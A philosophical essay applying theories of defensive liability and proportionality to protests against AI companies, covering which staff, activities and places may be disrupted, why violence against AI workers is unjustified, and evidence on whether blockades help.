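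## Checking which activities and places may be disrupted

Even if protesters knew which people at an AI company were liable, they would still have to decide which of those people's activities to disrupt. If an executive who directs dangerous work loses her claim to an undisturbed morning at the office, she does not obviously lose her claim to an undisturbed evening at home. The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, proposes a way to distinguish the activities protesters may disrupt from those they may not.

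Lim begins with two cases based on real protests. In *Home*, activists trespass at the home of an official who planned and carried out an unjust policy of separating immigrant children from their families. In *Train*, activists disrupt public transport at rush hour because their government has done too little about climate change. Critics accused both groups of choosing the wrong target, and Lim thinks the critics were largely right, but for a different reason in each case.

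### Protest as defence

Philosophers usually treat protest as a form of communication. This view is little help in choosing a target, because stopping the trains gets a message to a great many people. Lim points out that many protests are also defensive, in that they aim to stop or reduce an injustice. For example, employers directly reduce an injustice when they hire immigrants whom the law unjustly bars from working. Even an ordinary march can defend people excluded from public debate.

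On Lim's account, a person is a legitimate target of defence only if she passes two thresholds, one for her contribution to the injustice and one for how far her own agency is involved. Lim does not say how high to set either threshold, so his account could require that she be to blame, or only that she chose to contribute. *Train* fails this test, since few people think that taking the train to work makes someone answerable for a government's climate policy. The official in *Home* easily passes both thresholds, so the objection to *Home* must have a different basis.

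### What a liable person loses

A wrongdoer does not always lose the right he violates in others. A killer may plausibly lose his right not to be killed, but it would be wrong to torture a torturer. Many philosophers therefore say only that the right a wrongdoer loses must be roughly as important as the one he violates. This condition does not rule out torturing torturers, because a torturer's right not to be tortured is as important as his victim's.

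Lim starts instead from the control people normally have over their own lives. Someone who uses that control to violate other people's rights loses her claim against interference with what she is doing. How others may interfere then depends on what would reduce the injustice, within the limits of proportionality, necessity and prospect of success. A torturer does not become liable to be tortured just because he tortured someone.

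He describes what is lost as a claim against interference rather than against harm, because defending yourself doesn't always hurt anyone. If you escape an attacker by walking away, you spoil his plan without injuring him, and he has little ground for complaint. The account therefore suits blockades, which disrupt people's plans without hurting them.

The last step explains *Home*. A liable person loses her claim against interference only for the activities that cause the injustice. The official does his damage at work, so activists who disturb his evening at home interrupt something harmless. But the fact that a place is private does not by itself rule out disruption there. In Lim's variant, *Home\**, the official lives alone and plans the policy from his house, which makes him a legitimate target there. The same goes for a restaurant dinner at which officials plan an unjust policy.

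In *Train\**, the only passengers are people who work for companies that do serious environmental damage. Lim thinks disrupting their journey is misdirected even if every one of them is liable. They need to travel to work to do their jobs, but they also need to eat, and neither activity causes the damage.

A misdirected protest is wrong unless something important enough outweighs this, such as an emergency that leaves no time to find a better target. So a lawful protest can be worse in this respect than an unlawful one. For example, a group that stands legally on the pavement outside an executive's house during a birthday party has chosen a worse target than a group that trespasses in her office while she is planning a dangerous project.

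Protesters who have several legitimate targets should usually choose the one whose disruption would reduce the injustice most. In *Airport*, activists occupy a runway because air pollution falls most heavily on racial minorities. If commercial flights cause that injustice, they are legitimate targets, but the decisions of airline executives would probably be better ones. Lim makes an exception for cases like *Killing*, in which stopping one murder during a genocide is worthwhile even if the genocide continues, because we have reason to prevent each murder in itself. A day's work on an AI model seems more like one flight than one murder, since any catastrophe would come from the finished system. But preventing a single break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be worthwhile even if others followed.

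### From the laboratory to the shuttle bus

Lim does not discuss AI companies, so what follows extends his account to cases he did not consider.

A laboratory is the easiest case. If researchers are running experiments to make AI better at designing its own successors, and those experiments create an unjust threat, then a protest that interrupts them targets the right activity. However, an experiment on a computer can continue with nobody in the room. Locking out the people who monitor agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would interrupt the wrong activity and could make everyone less safe.

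Blocking the office door is much closer to interrupting the work itself than stopping a commuter train is, because the person loses less besides work. An engineer who finds the door blocked can still go to a café, see her dentist or go home, so she loses little except a morning's work in the office. On a stopped train, she can't do any of those things. This difference is the best answer to the objection that *Train\** may seem to protect people at the office door if it protects commuters, since walking through a door causes a catastrophe no more than riding a train does. The answer is incomplete, because the engineer may have left her medicine in her desk, and protesters who refused to let her fetch it would be interfering with something that endangers nobody.

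Timing also affects how defensive a protest is. Stop AI chained OpenAI's door on a day when the offices were closed, so its protest may have been effective as communication but was barely defensive. The people who sat in Anthropic's doorway in November came on a Thursday, when they could at least delay some research.

Stopping a staff shuttle is almost exactly like *Train\**. Everyone on board works for the company, so strangers aren't delayed, but the ride itself still doesn't create the danger. If some passengers are writing code on their laptops, the ride is partly work, just as the official's house is partly a workplace in *Home\**. However, stopping a full bus on the road confines the passengers, which deprives them of much more than the chance to work.

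At a recruitment event, an AI company's recruiter may well add to the danger by finding people to build the next model. If she is liable, interrupting her presentation could target the right person. But the students in the audience have not yet contributed to the danger, and they would lose the chance to hear about a job and ask questions. Offering them leaflets on the way in deprives no one of anything. If the recruiter is instead looking for people to test models for dangerous abilities, there may be no reason to interrupt her.

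An executive's private home, when she is not working there, is the same kind of case as *Home*. In *The Problem of Protesting at People's Homes* (Blog of the APA, 2020), the philosopher Andrew Fiala argues that politicians have a right to be off duty and that the problem is what an official does at work. He also argues that officials operate within systems, so protesters should go where the system makes its decisions. This second argument is weaker when applied to a chief executive, because she has far more freedom to change what the company does than a police officer has to change the law. But she still has as much right as anyone to be off duty.

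This account is difficult to apply to funders. In August 2026, members of the Sunrise Movement gathered outside the San Francisco home of a cryptocurrency billionaire to criticise his support for surveillance technology, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Group protests outside SF cryptocurrency billionaire's home over Flock cameras, surveillance use* (2026). Someone who funds a technology, such as an investor in an AI company, can approve a payment in a minute from anywhere, so there may be no working day to interrupt. That is frustrating for protesters, but the investor's dinner is still not a cause of the danger. They would have to rely on persuading him or on interrupting the work he pays for.

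### Causes, property and mistakes

Lim lists several ways to distinguish the causes of an injustice from its background conditions, and says that it doesn't matter for his purposes which is correct, but it matters a good deal for the shuttle. If a cause must be present only when the injustice occurs, riding a bus is a background condition, because people also ride buses to harmless jobs. If a cause is anything that affects when or how the injustice occurs, the bus ride may count, since an engineer who arrives late may finish the model late. By the same reasoning, her breakfast may count too. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a stricter test of what counts as a cause, or must consider what the person loses besides the work, as with the office door.

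Lim also leaves property for future work, although nearly every blockade interferes with someone's use of it. A company that endangers people has little reason to complain about losing the use of its own entrance for a morning. But its landlord and other tenants may depend on the same entrance, and they have done nothing to justify losing access. It would be a mistake to treat Lim's account as permission to wreck equipment. He mentions destroying a coal plant as an example of defensive action, but he does not explain which objects are legitimate targets or what protesters owe to other people who rely on them.

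On Lim's account, whether a target is legitimate depends on the facts, whatever the protesters believed. Suppose they block a floor because they have good reason to think a team there is training a dangerous model, but the team is actually adapting an old model to translate documents. They have chosen the wrong target, even if their mistake is understandable. Lim recognises that this standard is demanding, because much unjust work happens out of public view. He suggests that a later version of the account might allow protesters to choose any target they could reasonably regard as a cause of the injustice.

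It makes sense to keep both standards, as for protesters who mistakenly block a harmless company. Whether the protesters have wronged the translators depends on the facts, but whether they are to blame for it depends on the evidence. The company might have less right to complain if it had kept secret which team did what, but the translators did not choose that secrecy.

### Homes where someone is working

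An executive who directs a dangerous project from her spare room resembles the official in *Home\**, but that case is much easier because the official lives alone. If the executive lives with her husband and two children, a protest at her home also disturbs them, even though they aren't directing the project.

Lim replies that relatives may be implicated themselves if they knowingly give a wrongdoer emotional or material support. This is hard to reconcile with *Train\**, because if eating dinner does not cause the injustice, neither does cooking it. He admits that children raise special difficulties and sets them aside, but protesters outside a family home can't. Adults who have done nothing wrong suffer too. A former acting US secretary of homeland security, writing for the Heritage Foundation, recalled that protests at his home were particularly difficult for his wife, who was active in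 the local community.

An American case resembles *Home*. In 1985, opponents of abortion gathered at least six times outside the Wisconsin home of a doctor who apparently performed abortions at clinics in neighbouring towns. The groups ranged from 11 people to more than 40, and at least once they blocked the exits. The town then banned picketing at people's homes. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban, which the majority interpreted as covering only protests aimed at a particular house. The majority reasoned that people can usually walk away from speech they don't want to hear, but someone at home is "captive" because she has nowhere else to retreat. They left open what should happen if a resident uses the home as a place of business, as the official does in *Home\**.

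That decision is about the law, but its reasoning also helps explain why trespass at an office is usually less serious than trespass at a home. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators who entered the lobby of an OpenAI office near Seattle with balloons and a chorus of "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". They may have had no right to be there, but a lobby is where a company receives strangers, and the staff could go home afterwards.

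People at home also have more reason to be afraid. According to Fortune (2026), a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and two days later two other people allegedly shot at it from a car. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the firebombing and all intimidation and harassment. Very few protesters would ever do such a thing, but a family at home can't tell whether someone in the crowd outside would.

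British law restricts some protests at people's homes. Verfassungsblog's *Protesting Outside The Homes Of Politicians* (2025) explains that Parliament made it an offence to harass people in their homes after animal rights activists targeted employees of pharmaceutical companies with "home visits". Those visits frequently involved arson, damage and intimidation. In 2026 Parliament added a broader offence that covers protests at the homes of public office-holders, including MPs and local councillors. According to the civil liberties group Liberty, it does not apply to Downing Street, where the prime minister lives and works. An executive's home office differs from Downing Street because it has no guards and no long history as a place of protest.

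Justice William Brennan, who dissented in the Wisconsin case, thought the town could deal with these problems by limiting the number of protesters, their hours and their noise, and would then have no reason to ban one person walking silently with a sign. This is a strong argument against a total legal ban, although the majority thought even a single picketer could invade a family's privacy.

A silent protester with a sign outside an executive's home will not stop her video calls. Noise might, but it would also disturb her children. A protest at a shared home is therefore unlikely to interrupt the executive's work without disturbing her family. Its main effect may be to make her so uncomfortable that she gives in, which would put pressure on her private life rather than interfere with what she is doing wrong.

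Protesters can usually go to the company's offices instead of an executive's home, so that her family is not affected. She may then avoid a disruption that her junior colleagues have to put up with, because she can work from home and they can't. They could reasonably resent that, but the unfairness does not justify subjecting her children to a protest at home.

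## Setting the most a liable person can be made to bear

Protesters can impose too great a burden on a liable person even when they block the right activity. Narrow proportionality limits the burden that her liability can justify. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, holds that in practice there is always some limit. Nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture, for example, though many people have been liable to lethal force.

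The limit on a person's liability can be higher than the harm he threatens. McMahan thinks a torturer can be liable to be killed if that is the only way to stop him, even though he would lose more by dying than his victim would by being tortured. But the limit can also be low enough to leave a victim with no permissible defence, as when she could prevent a slap only by killing. A defender tests necessity by comparing a defensive act with other ways of preventing the harm, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing.

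### Prevention, responsibility and rights

The limit depends partly on how much harm the defence would prevent. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a man who tries to murder a woman by pinching her, because he wrongly believes she has haemophilia and would die from a pinch. The pinch would hurt her only for a moment, but she can't stop him without killing him. He is as culpable as other would-be murderers, but McMahan thinks she may not kill him, because killing him would prevent only a pinch.

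Helen Frowe, whom McMahan quotes, thinks you may kill someone who is trying to murder you even if an illness is certain to kill you the next day. For her, averting his threat is enough, even if you gain very little. Her disagreement with McMahan matters if a rival would soon build the same dangerous AI. Suppose stopping one company would delay a catastrophe by a month. McMahan would weigh the burden on its staff against a month of everyone's life, while Frowe could weigh it against the whole catastrophe. Either benefit would easily justify making the staff lose a morning, if a blockade could stop the company.

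The limit may also depend on how responsible the person is. McMahan holds that someone who acts under duress is liable to less harm than someone who poses the same threat with no excuse. He still thinks a conscientious driver whose car threatens a pedestrian can be liable to lethal force, because one of the two must die. It is harder to justify imposing more harm on a barely responsible person than she would have caused.

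Suppose a cyclist glances at her phone and is about to knock over a pedestrian, who will sprain his wrist. If he can stop her only with a shove that bruises her, he may shove her. If he can stop her only by pushing her into a wall and breaking her arm, he should probably accept the sprain, because a broken arm is too much harm to impose on her for a moment's carelessness. But if she is riding at him out of spite, he may even break her arm if that is the only way to stop her.

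Jonathan Quong disagrees and thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right that the attacker threatens. He compares two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of whom is acting under mild pressure from other people. He finds it hard to believe that the victims are allowed to harm one mugger more than the other.

Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, explains how Quong measures this. Suppose Albert is about to break Betty's arm, which would cause her 30 units of harm, and he could justify breaking it only if doing so saved somebody else from more than 120 units. Betty's right then has a strength of 120, so she may impose up to 120 units of harm on Albert to stop him.

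The same ratio leads to a different conclusion about the careless cyclist. If a sprained wrist counts as 10 units of harm, a bruise as 2 and a broken arm as 30, the pedestrian's right has a strength of 40, so both the careless cyclist and the spiteful one would be liable to a broken arm.

Steinhoff objects that the measure is circular, because someone who thinks you may kill to save your finger can say that the right to a finger is very strong. He also points out that most Western legal systems require more restraint against a fully excused attacker. Quong can't explain this, because the victim's right is the same whether or not the attacker is excused. The second objection is persuasive. Quong's muggers may seem equally liable partly because victims can rarely tell how much pressure a mugger is under. That uncertainty is a reason to forgive a victim who misjudges the limit, but it doesn't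 show that the limit is the same for every mugger.

Peter Vallentyne defends a position between the two in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*. He thinks the limit rises with a person's responsibility, but that people may use some defensive force even against someone who bears none.

McMahan's view implies a much lower limit for a careful AI engineer than for a colleague who knows the work is unjustifiably dangerous. Quong might deny that the careful engineer is liable at all, but if both are liable, his view would set an equally high limit for both, because the same people's right to life is at stake. Losing a morning to a protest is below the limit on either view, but an injury might not be.

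### What a blockade costs the staff

According to Levy, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, the activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's doors were trying to stop employees from going to work. Lost working time is therefore a cost that protesters intend, but staff may bear others too:

- Lost hours are usually the mildest cost. A salaried engineer still gets paid and may be able to work somewhere else, but a contractor who is paid by the hour could lose her wages.
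- Missed deadlines can be more serious. If the engineer finishes training a dangerous model late, that is what the protesters wanted. If she misses the deadline for her visa application because the papers are in her desk, she suffers a serious loss that makes nobody safer.
- Embarrassment may be brief, but it can also last for years if somebody films her arguing with protesters and posts the video.
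- Fear is potentially the worst of these costs, because she may take it home with her and still feel it long after the protesters have left.

Protesters can justify the lost hours most easily, because the engineer isn't doing dangerous work while she is stuck outside. Embarrassing or frightening her doesn't by itself stop her work. It might make her resign and so reduce the danger, but the protesters would then be using her distress to pressure her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may be liable to less harm when others use her as a means than when they stop her from posing a threat. If so, protesters can justify less harm when they frighten her than when they delay her.

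Staff have reason to be afraid. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Stop AI said it had removed the co-founder that year. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a man over the April 2026 firebombing of Altman's home, in which nobody was hurt. He pleaded not guilty. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

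*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police in San Francisco have also responded to several other threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Some threats are less serious than they sound. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who was frustrated by Claude's answers and threatened, apparently as a joke, to blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

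During the November lockdown, OpenAI told staff to remove their badges outside and not to wear the company's logo, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco office after activist threat raises alarm*. Peaceful protesters are not to blame for other people's threats, but they know that people inside the building have received them, so they should count the fear that a crowd at the door may cause, even unintentionally.

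### Ten blocked mornings

If protesters block the same engineer on ten mornings, she loses about 40 hours, or a full working week. That is far below the limit of about 146 days that Bazargan's formula gave for someone with 1% of the responsibility for one death. However, that limit applies only if her lost time would prevent the death, and ten blockades may achieve very little.

The limit on what a liable person can be made to bear applies to all protests combined. If it applied to each protest separately, protesters could take a year of her working life, half a day at a time, without ever exceeding it. Different groups also share the same limit, just as someone who owes $100 doesn't owe $100 to each of ten debt collectors. Ten groups that each block her once take as much from her as one group that blocks her ten times.

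Each blockade must also achieve something. McMahan imagines a woman who stops an attacker by shooting him in one leg and then shoots him in the other. The second shot wrongs him because he can no longer hurt her. If a company responds to the third blockade by arranging for everyone to work equally well from home, the remaining seven blockades may inconvenience the engineer without preventing anything.

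A protester could reply that the engineer keeps going back to work, like a burglar who returns every night and can't complain of being locked out each time. The engineer does add to the danger each week, and she may become liable to bear more as she does. But the burglar attempts a new theft each time, whereas she may be contributing to a single model all year. The most she can be made to bear depends on her whole contribution, and a second protest doesn't by itself raise that limit.

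The harm may also grow faster than the number of mornings lost. Most people can catch up after one lost morning, but a contractor who misses ten in a month might lose her job. Someone who keeps meeting the same protesters may begin to wonder whether they are following her.

It is less clear whether protesters should add up the costs to different people. If 500 liable engineers each lose four hours, together they lose 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. Frances Kamm thinks a defender should weigh the harm to each wrongdoer separately against the wrong, and that if each harm is proportionate, so is the total. Many philosophers find this hard to accept when it allows a defender to kill any number of attackers to save one person, especially if the attackers are not fully to blame. It is easier to accept when each engineer loses a morning, because each can make up her own time.

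### If the threat is extinction

The most serious objection is that these limits seem to disappear if AI could kill everyone. Suppose an engineer bears one millionth of the responsibility for a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Bazargan's formula would make her liable to bear harm equivalent to 8,000 deaths, far more than anyone could impose on her. Quong's view doesn't obviously help, because the right at stake is the right to life. If protesters may lock her out because she endangers humanity, it is hard to see why they may not injure or kill her for the same reason.

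At least one activist seems to have reasoned this way. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the man whose alleged threats led to the OpenAI lockdown had claimed almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

Even a low limit on the engineer's liability might not protect her, because McMahan, like Bazargan, thinks a defender may go beyond that limit when doing so is the lesser evil.

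One reply is that each employee bears very little responsibility. This helps the careful engineer, but not an executive who knowingly ignored a serious danger. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who wants to drown someone in a bathtub offers $20 to anyone who helps. While he holds the victim down, 110 people each pour in a litre of water, although 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems plausible that the victim is morally permitted to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. The helpers are much more culpable than the careful engineer because they know they are taking part in a murder.

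The danger is also disputed, which matters more as the harm to the employee increases. If protesters block an engineer's door and later discover that her work was safe, they can apologise and compensate her for the lost morning, but they can't do either if they have killed her. A 5% chance of extinction is a good reason to act, but not to do something as irreversible as killing her.

The objection fails because harming one person has no realistic prospect of preventing the catastrophe. Uncertainty alone would not defeat it, since even a small chance of eight billion deaths is terrible. Much of the objection's force comes from imagining someone about to press a button, whom a bystander could stop in time. No AI company employee is in that position, because colleagues would continue the work, the company would hire a replacement, and rivals would carry on. Similarly, McMahan's pincher intended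 murder but was not liable to be killed, because killing him would have prevented almost nothing.

Nobody has evidence that killing an engineer would reduce the chance of extinction by even one in a billion. An objector could say that so small a reduction would be enough, because it would save eight lives on average. But a defender can't justify killing someone with a number she has invented, especially when the killing could easily increase the danger by discrediting people who are trying to regulate AI or making companies more secretive. This also answers the lesser-evil argument, which would justify the killing only if it prevented a greater evil.

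Peaceful alternatives are another reason to reject violence. McMahan describes a slightly negligent person who will leave someone paralysed unless the victim defends herself. Killing him is certain to save her, while a harmless defence has a 99.9% chance of doing so. McMahan thinks she should choose the harmless defence. Critics of AI also have peaceful options, though with worse odds. Goldman reports that the head of PauseAI US was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress at the time of the attack on Altman's home. Lobbying may fail, but that would not make killing an engineer more effective.

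In *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, Flanigan argues that self-defence permits much less political violence than its supporters think. People who fight the police usually can't win, so their violence often fails the test of necessity. It may also be disproportionate, as when they would need to kill an officer to avoid a much less serious wrong, such as unjust detention. Flanigan is writing about resistance to governments, so applying this to AI companies goes beyond his argument.

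Flanigan adds that the people within reach are often the least responsible. In his example, the state has sentenced an innocent woman to death, and she can escape only by killing a prison guard who doesn't know about the evidence that would clear her. The judges and prosecutors who refuse to look at that evidence are more responsible, but killing them is impossible or would not save her. Someone who attacked an AI company's office would probably encounter a security guard or a receptionist before anyone who decides what the company builds.

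Flanigan thinks violence can sometimes be a fitting protest even when it is futile. For example, a small boy may kick a much larger bully who keeps taking his lunch money, although the kick won't stop the bully. This argument does not extend to violence against AI staff. It applies only to people whom a wrongdoer has left with a choice between giving in and resisting hopelessly, and only when nothing less forceful would adequately express their rejection of how the wrongdoer treats them. People who fear AI can still vote, campaign, strike and sit in front of a door, and a firebomb is far more harmful than the boy's kick.

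## Checking whether the protest reduces the danger

Violence against AI staff is wrong partly because it would not prevent a catastrophe. A blockade harms people far less, but protesters still need some reason to think it makes AI less dangerous.

### Whether a useless cost wrongs anyone

In one of McMahan's cases, a murderer has to hold down a lever for several minutes to send a trolley towards a woman trapped on the track. He has strapped himself to the lever so that it stays down. She can send one very painful electric shock to him along the rails, but she knows it won't save her. If we feel that she may send it anyway, McMahan suspects we are thinking of what the murderer deserves, of deterring other people or of the woman's dignity. He argues that without reasons like these, the shock would wrong even a murderer. Liability determines who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear,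 and shocking the murderer wouldn't spare anyone else from harm.

A harm can also avert a threat and still be unnecessary. Suppose an attacker is about to kill a woman. She can walk away safely and call the police, who will restrain him without hurting him, or she can shoot him dead. Both options are certain to save her. Internalists and externalists both think she should walk away. Internalists, such as McMahan, think that shooting the attacker would wrong him, because he is not liable to unnecessary harm. Externalists think that he made himself liable by attacking her, so shooting him would be wrong but would not wrong *him*.

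As Bowen notes in *Necessity and Liability*, internalism seems to imply that the attacker may shoot back at his victim and that other people may help him, which is hard to accept. McMahan defends the more modest claim that a bystander may knock the gun out of the victim's hand, even if this injures the hand, as long as the victim can still get away. An externalist has trouble explaining why the bystander may do this if the attacker has no right not to be killed. Bowen also sides with the internalists, because externalism leaves people liable to pointless harm.

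The same goes for protesters who chain a company's door shut to delay dangerous work by a morning, when the company would have agreed to the delay if asked. Only an internalist would say they wronged the executive who directs the work.

The disagreement narrows if the blockade achieves nothing. Helen Frowe is an externalist, but in *The Role of Necessity in Liability to Defensive Harm* (2016) she counts a harm as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. She and McMahan would therefore agree that nobody is liable to a useless blockade. Quong does not make liability depend on effectiveness, but he thinks that a liable person has a right to be rescued from needless harm. As *Rescue and Necessity* explains his view, someone who destroys an attacker's four limbs when destroying one would have been enough has failed to save the other three when doing so would have required no sacrifice.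 An executive whom protesters lock out to no effect could make a similar complaint.

Necessity sometimes favours a less effective method. McMahan imagines that someone can save 100 people either by killing ten culpable attackers, which has a 99% chance of working, or by killing one attacker and two bystanders, which is certain to work. He thinks the rescuer should accept the 99% chance. Similarly, protesters may have to choose a slightly less effective protest if it spares cleaners and neighbouring tenants.

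### What a few hours of delay achieves

A blockade could reduce the danger most directly by delaying the work. A much longer delay at Anthropic gives some idea of what this might achieve. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its own security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

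The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expects the pause to achieve much less. In the group's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

A four-hour stoppage is 1/252 as long as six weeks. If the effect shrinks in proportion, stopping pretraining for four hours would postpone dangerous capabilities by 11 to 17 minutes. A blockade might cause less delay than that, because computers can keep training a model while the staff are outside, or more, because it could interrupt the research that Anthropic's pause didn't stop. But even if all research at one company stopped for four hours and nobody caught up later, the delay would probably be no more than about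 four hours, and rival companies would have kept working.

Anthropic also planned to use its six weeks to make the model safer, and nobody can do that work during a blockade that also keeps out the safety team.

Deterring a recruit could slow a company down more than blocking a door. If an engineer turns down a job and the company hires someone 90% as productive, it loses a tenth of a year's work, about as much as if 52 engineers each missed a morning. But it is uncertain whether blockades deter anyone, and they may deter the wrong people. Applicants who already worry about AI are more likely to listen to the protesters, and the company might be less dangerous with them on staff.

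### What disruption does to public opinion

Much of the evidence on disruptive protest comes from climate activism. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial in Britain. The trial compared 2,573 people who had just read one of 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 people who had not. Among the readers, the share who named the environment as one of the country's top problems was 13 percentage points higher (baseline 13%), and support for three environmental policies was 3 points higher (baseline 47%). But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points lower (baseline 54%).

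The trial found no measurable effect on what people intended to do, which slightly weakens the case that blockades will change careers. The researchers lean towards thinking that the protests did more good than harm. They asked 12 colleagues whether the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of environmentalists. Six thought it did, one thought the opposite and five were too uncertain to say.

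An earlier study by Vandeweerdt found a small backlash against the protesters' demands. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), participants who read a news story about either a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain were 10% to 19% more likely than the control group to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about the Danish blockade, which was a protest against new motorways, became more likely to support building them. If AI protests work in the same way, Stop AI could make people more worried about AI but less willing to ban it.

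German studies suggest that blockades mainly damage the protesters' own reputation. Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* describes two surveys and two experiments on climate protests. Blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced sympathy for the protesters, especially among left-leaning people, but did not change support for their policies. Ordinary demonstrations increased sympathy. In another experiment, Joly, Wagner and Carstens found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their minds about the protesters' goals.

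Most of these experiments measure what happens just after someone encounters a single protest. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines a three-year British campaign against new oil and gas licences. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Newspapers wrote mostly about the disruption. The researchers found no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or the licences, although the campaign probably drew attention to the latter. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, and politicians used it to justify harsher treatment of protesters.

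A blockade can make a group famous without many people learning what the group wants. The risk is greater when protesters want different things, as they did outside Anthropic in November 2026.

Backlash against a protest may fade. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* describes research by Social Change Lab on animal rights activists who disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, in 2023. The researchers conclude that an initial backlash does not inevitably do lasting damage to a cause.

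These findings may not apply to AI. *An expert survey on social movements and protest* found that 69% of experts thought disruption could help causes that already have high public awareness and support, such as climate change. By contrast, a poll found that 78% of the British public thought disruptive protest hinders a cause. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the researcher Nylund suggests that people may separate climate activists from their cause more easily than in some other movements. The campaign against dangerous AI is newer, and people who first hear of it when somebody blocks a door may find it harder to separate the activists from the cause.

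### Pressing executives and legislators

Anthropic announced its pause 11 days after protesters blocked its doorway. The timing is weak evidence that the protest worked, because Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons and said the delay began in November. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI protesters from the campaign against genetically modified food, argues that pressure on AI companies is unlikely to stop development, since they respond less to short-term profit than biotech companies did. It adds that public pressure has sometimes changed the decisions of large technology companies.

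A law would delay AI development far more than locking an office door would. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

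Two months is roughly 6,000 times as long as 14 minutes, the middle of the range for a four-hour stoppage. The estimates concern different milestones, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a blockade which raised the chance of such a rule by 1 in 6,000 would achieve as much as the stoppage itself, while one that lowered the chance by the same amount would cancel the stoppage's benefit. Nobody could detect a change that small, and the climate studies don't establish which direction is more likely. Protesters could therefore do the most good, and also the most damage, by influencing an audience.

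### Using staff to send a message

If a factory leaks poison only while people are working in it, protesters can stop the leak by locking the workers out. But suppose the leak continues whether or not anyone is inside, and protesters lock the workers out because a television crew will come to film the lockout. The workers lose a morning of work in both cases, but in the second the protesters are using them to attract attention.

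An engineer who contributes to a danger might be liable to a small harm that persuades lawmakers to reduce that danger. McMahan accepts that an attacker may be liable to some harm that deters other people or affirms his victim's moral status, and those effects, like persuasion, depend on what people think. People may be liable to less harm when others use them as a means, so the limit would be lower than for a protest that directly stops the engineer's work, but a single lost morning is probably still below it.

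Necessity is a bigger problem. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's empty offices still attracted news coverage and led to a trial at which a Stop AI member could make her case. Just Stop Oil attracted a lot of attention by throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting, without keeping any oil workers from their jobs. Vandeweerdt says that peaceful protests barely get any attention, so some disruption may be necessary, but it doesn't follow that the disruption must fall on engineers. If protesters could attract as much attention without keeping anyone from work, internalists would say that the protesters wrong the staff they keep out.

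Protesters might answer that they are standing up for themselves, whether or not anyone listens. Bowen discusses a similar argument for using force that cannot save a victim. On this view, an attacker treats his victim as less than an equal, and she may use some force to affirm her standing. Bowen asks why harming the attacker would affirm it better than a harmless act would. The same question applies to protests that harm AI company staff, because a protester can declare that her life matters by holding up a sign on the pavement outside.

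Avia Pasternak argues that political rioting can be a form of defensive harm. Mouser's *How to Read a Riot* builds on her account by emphasising what rioters express. For Mouser, expression can succeed even if the audience does not take it up, so a riot might defend people's dignity without changing policy. This reasoning gives little support to a blockade of AI staff. Mouser is writing about people whose own state has failed to protect their basic liberties, sometimes for generations, and who want that state to include them fully. Mouser allows that people could resist corporations by similar means, but most people who fear AI have not suffered that kind of exclusion, and the engineers they would blockade did not exclude them.

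### Costs that people already owe

Perhaps protesters don't need to show that the engineer has lost any right. Suppose a ship leaks oil onto a beach even though its crew took every reasonable precaution. The sailors have done nothing wrong, but they should probably spend a morning helping the villagers clean up. Someone who helps to create a danger may likewise have a duty to spend some of her time reducing it. Tadros would call her liable in his broad sense, even if she has forfeited no right.

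Whether the protest works still matters under this duty. If the sailors spent the morning standing in a car park, the beach would be no cleaner and they would still owe their help. People can also usually choose how to fulfil such a duty, so an engineer who spends her weekends testing models for dangerous abilities may already have given more than a morning's help. Protesters who also take up her Thursday would need a reason to think she owes more.

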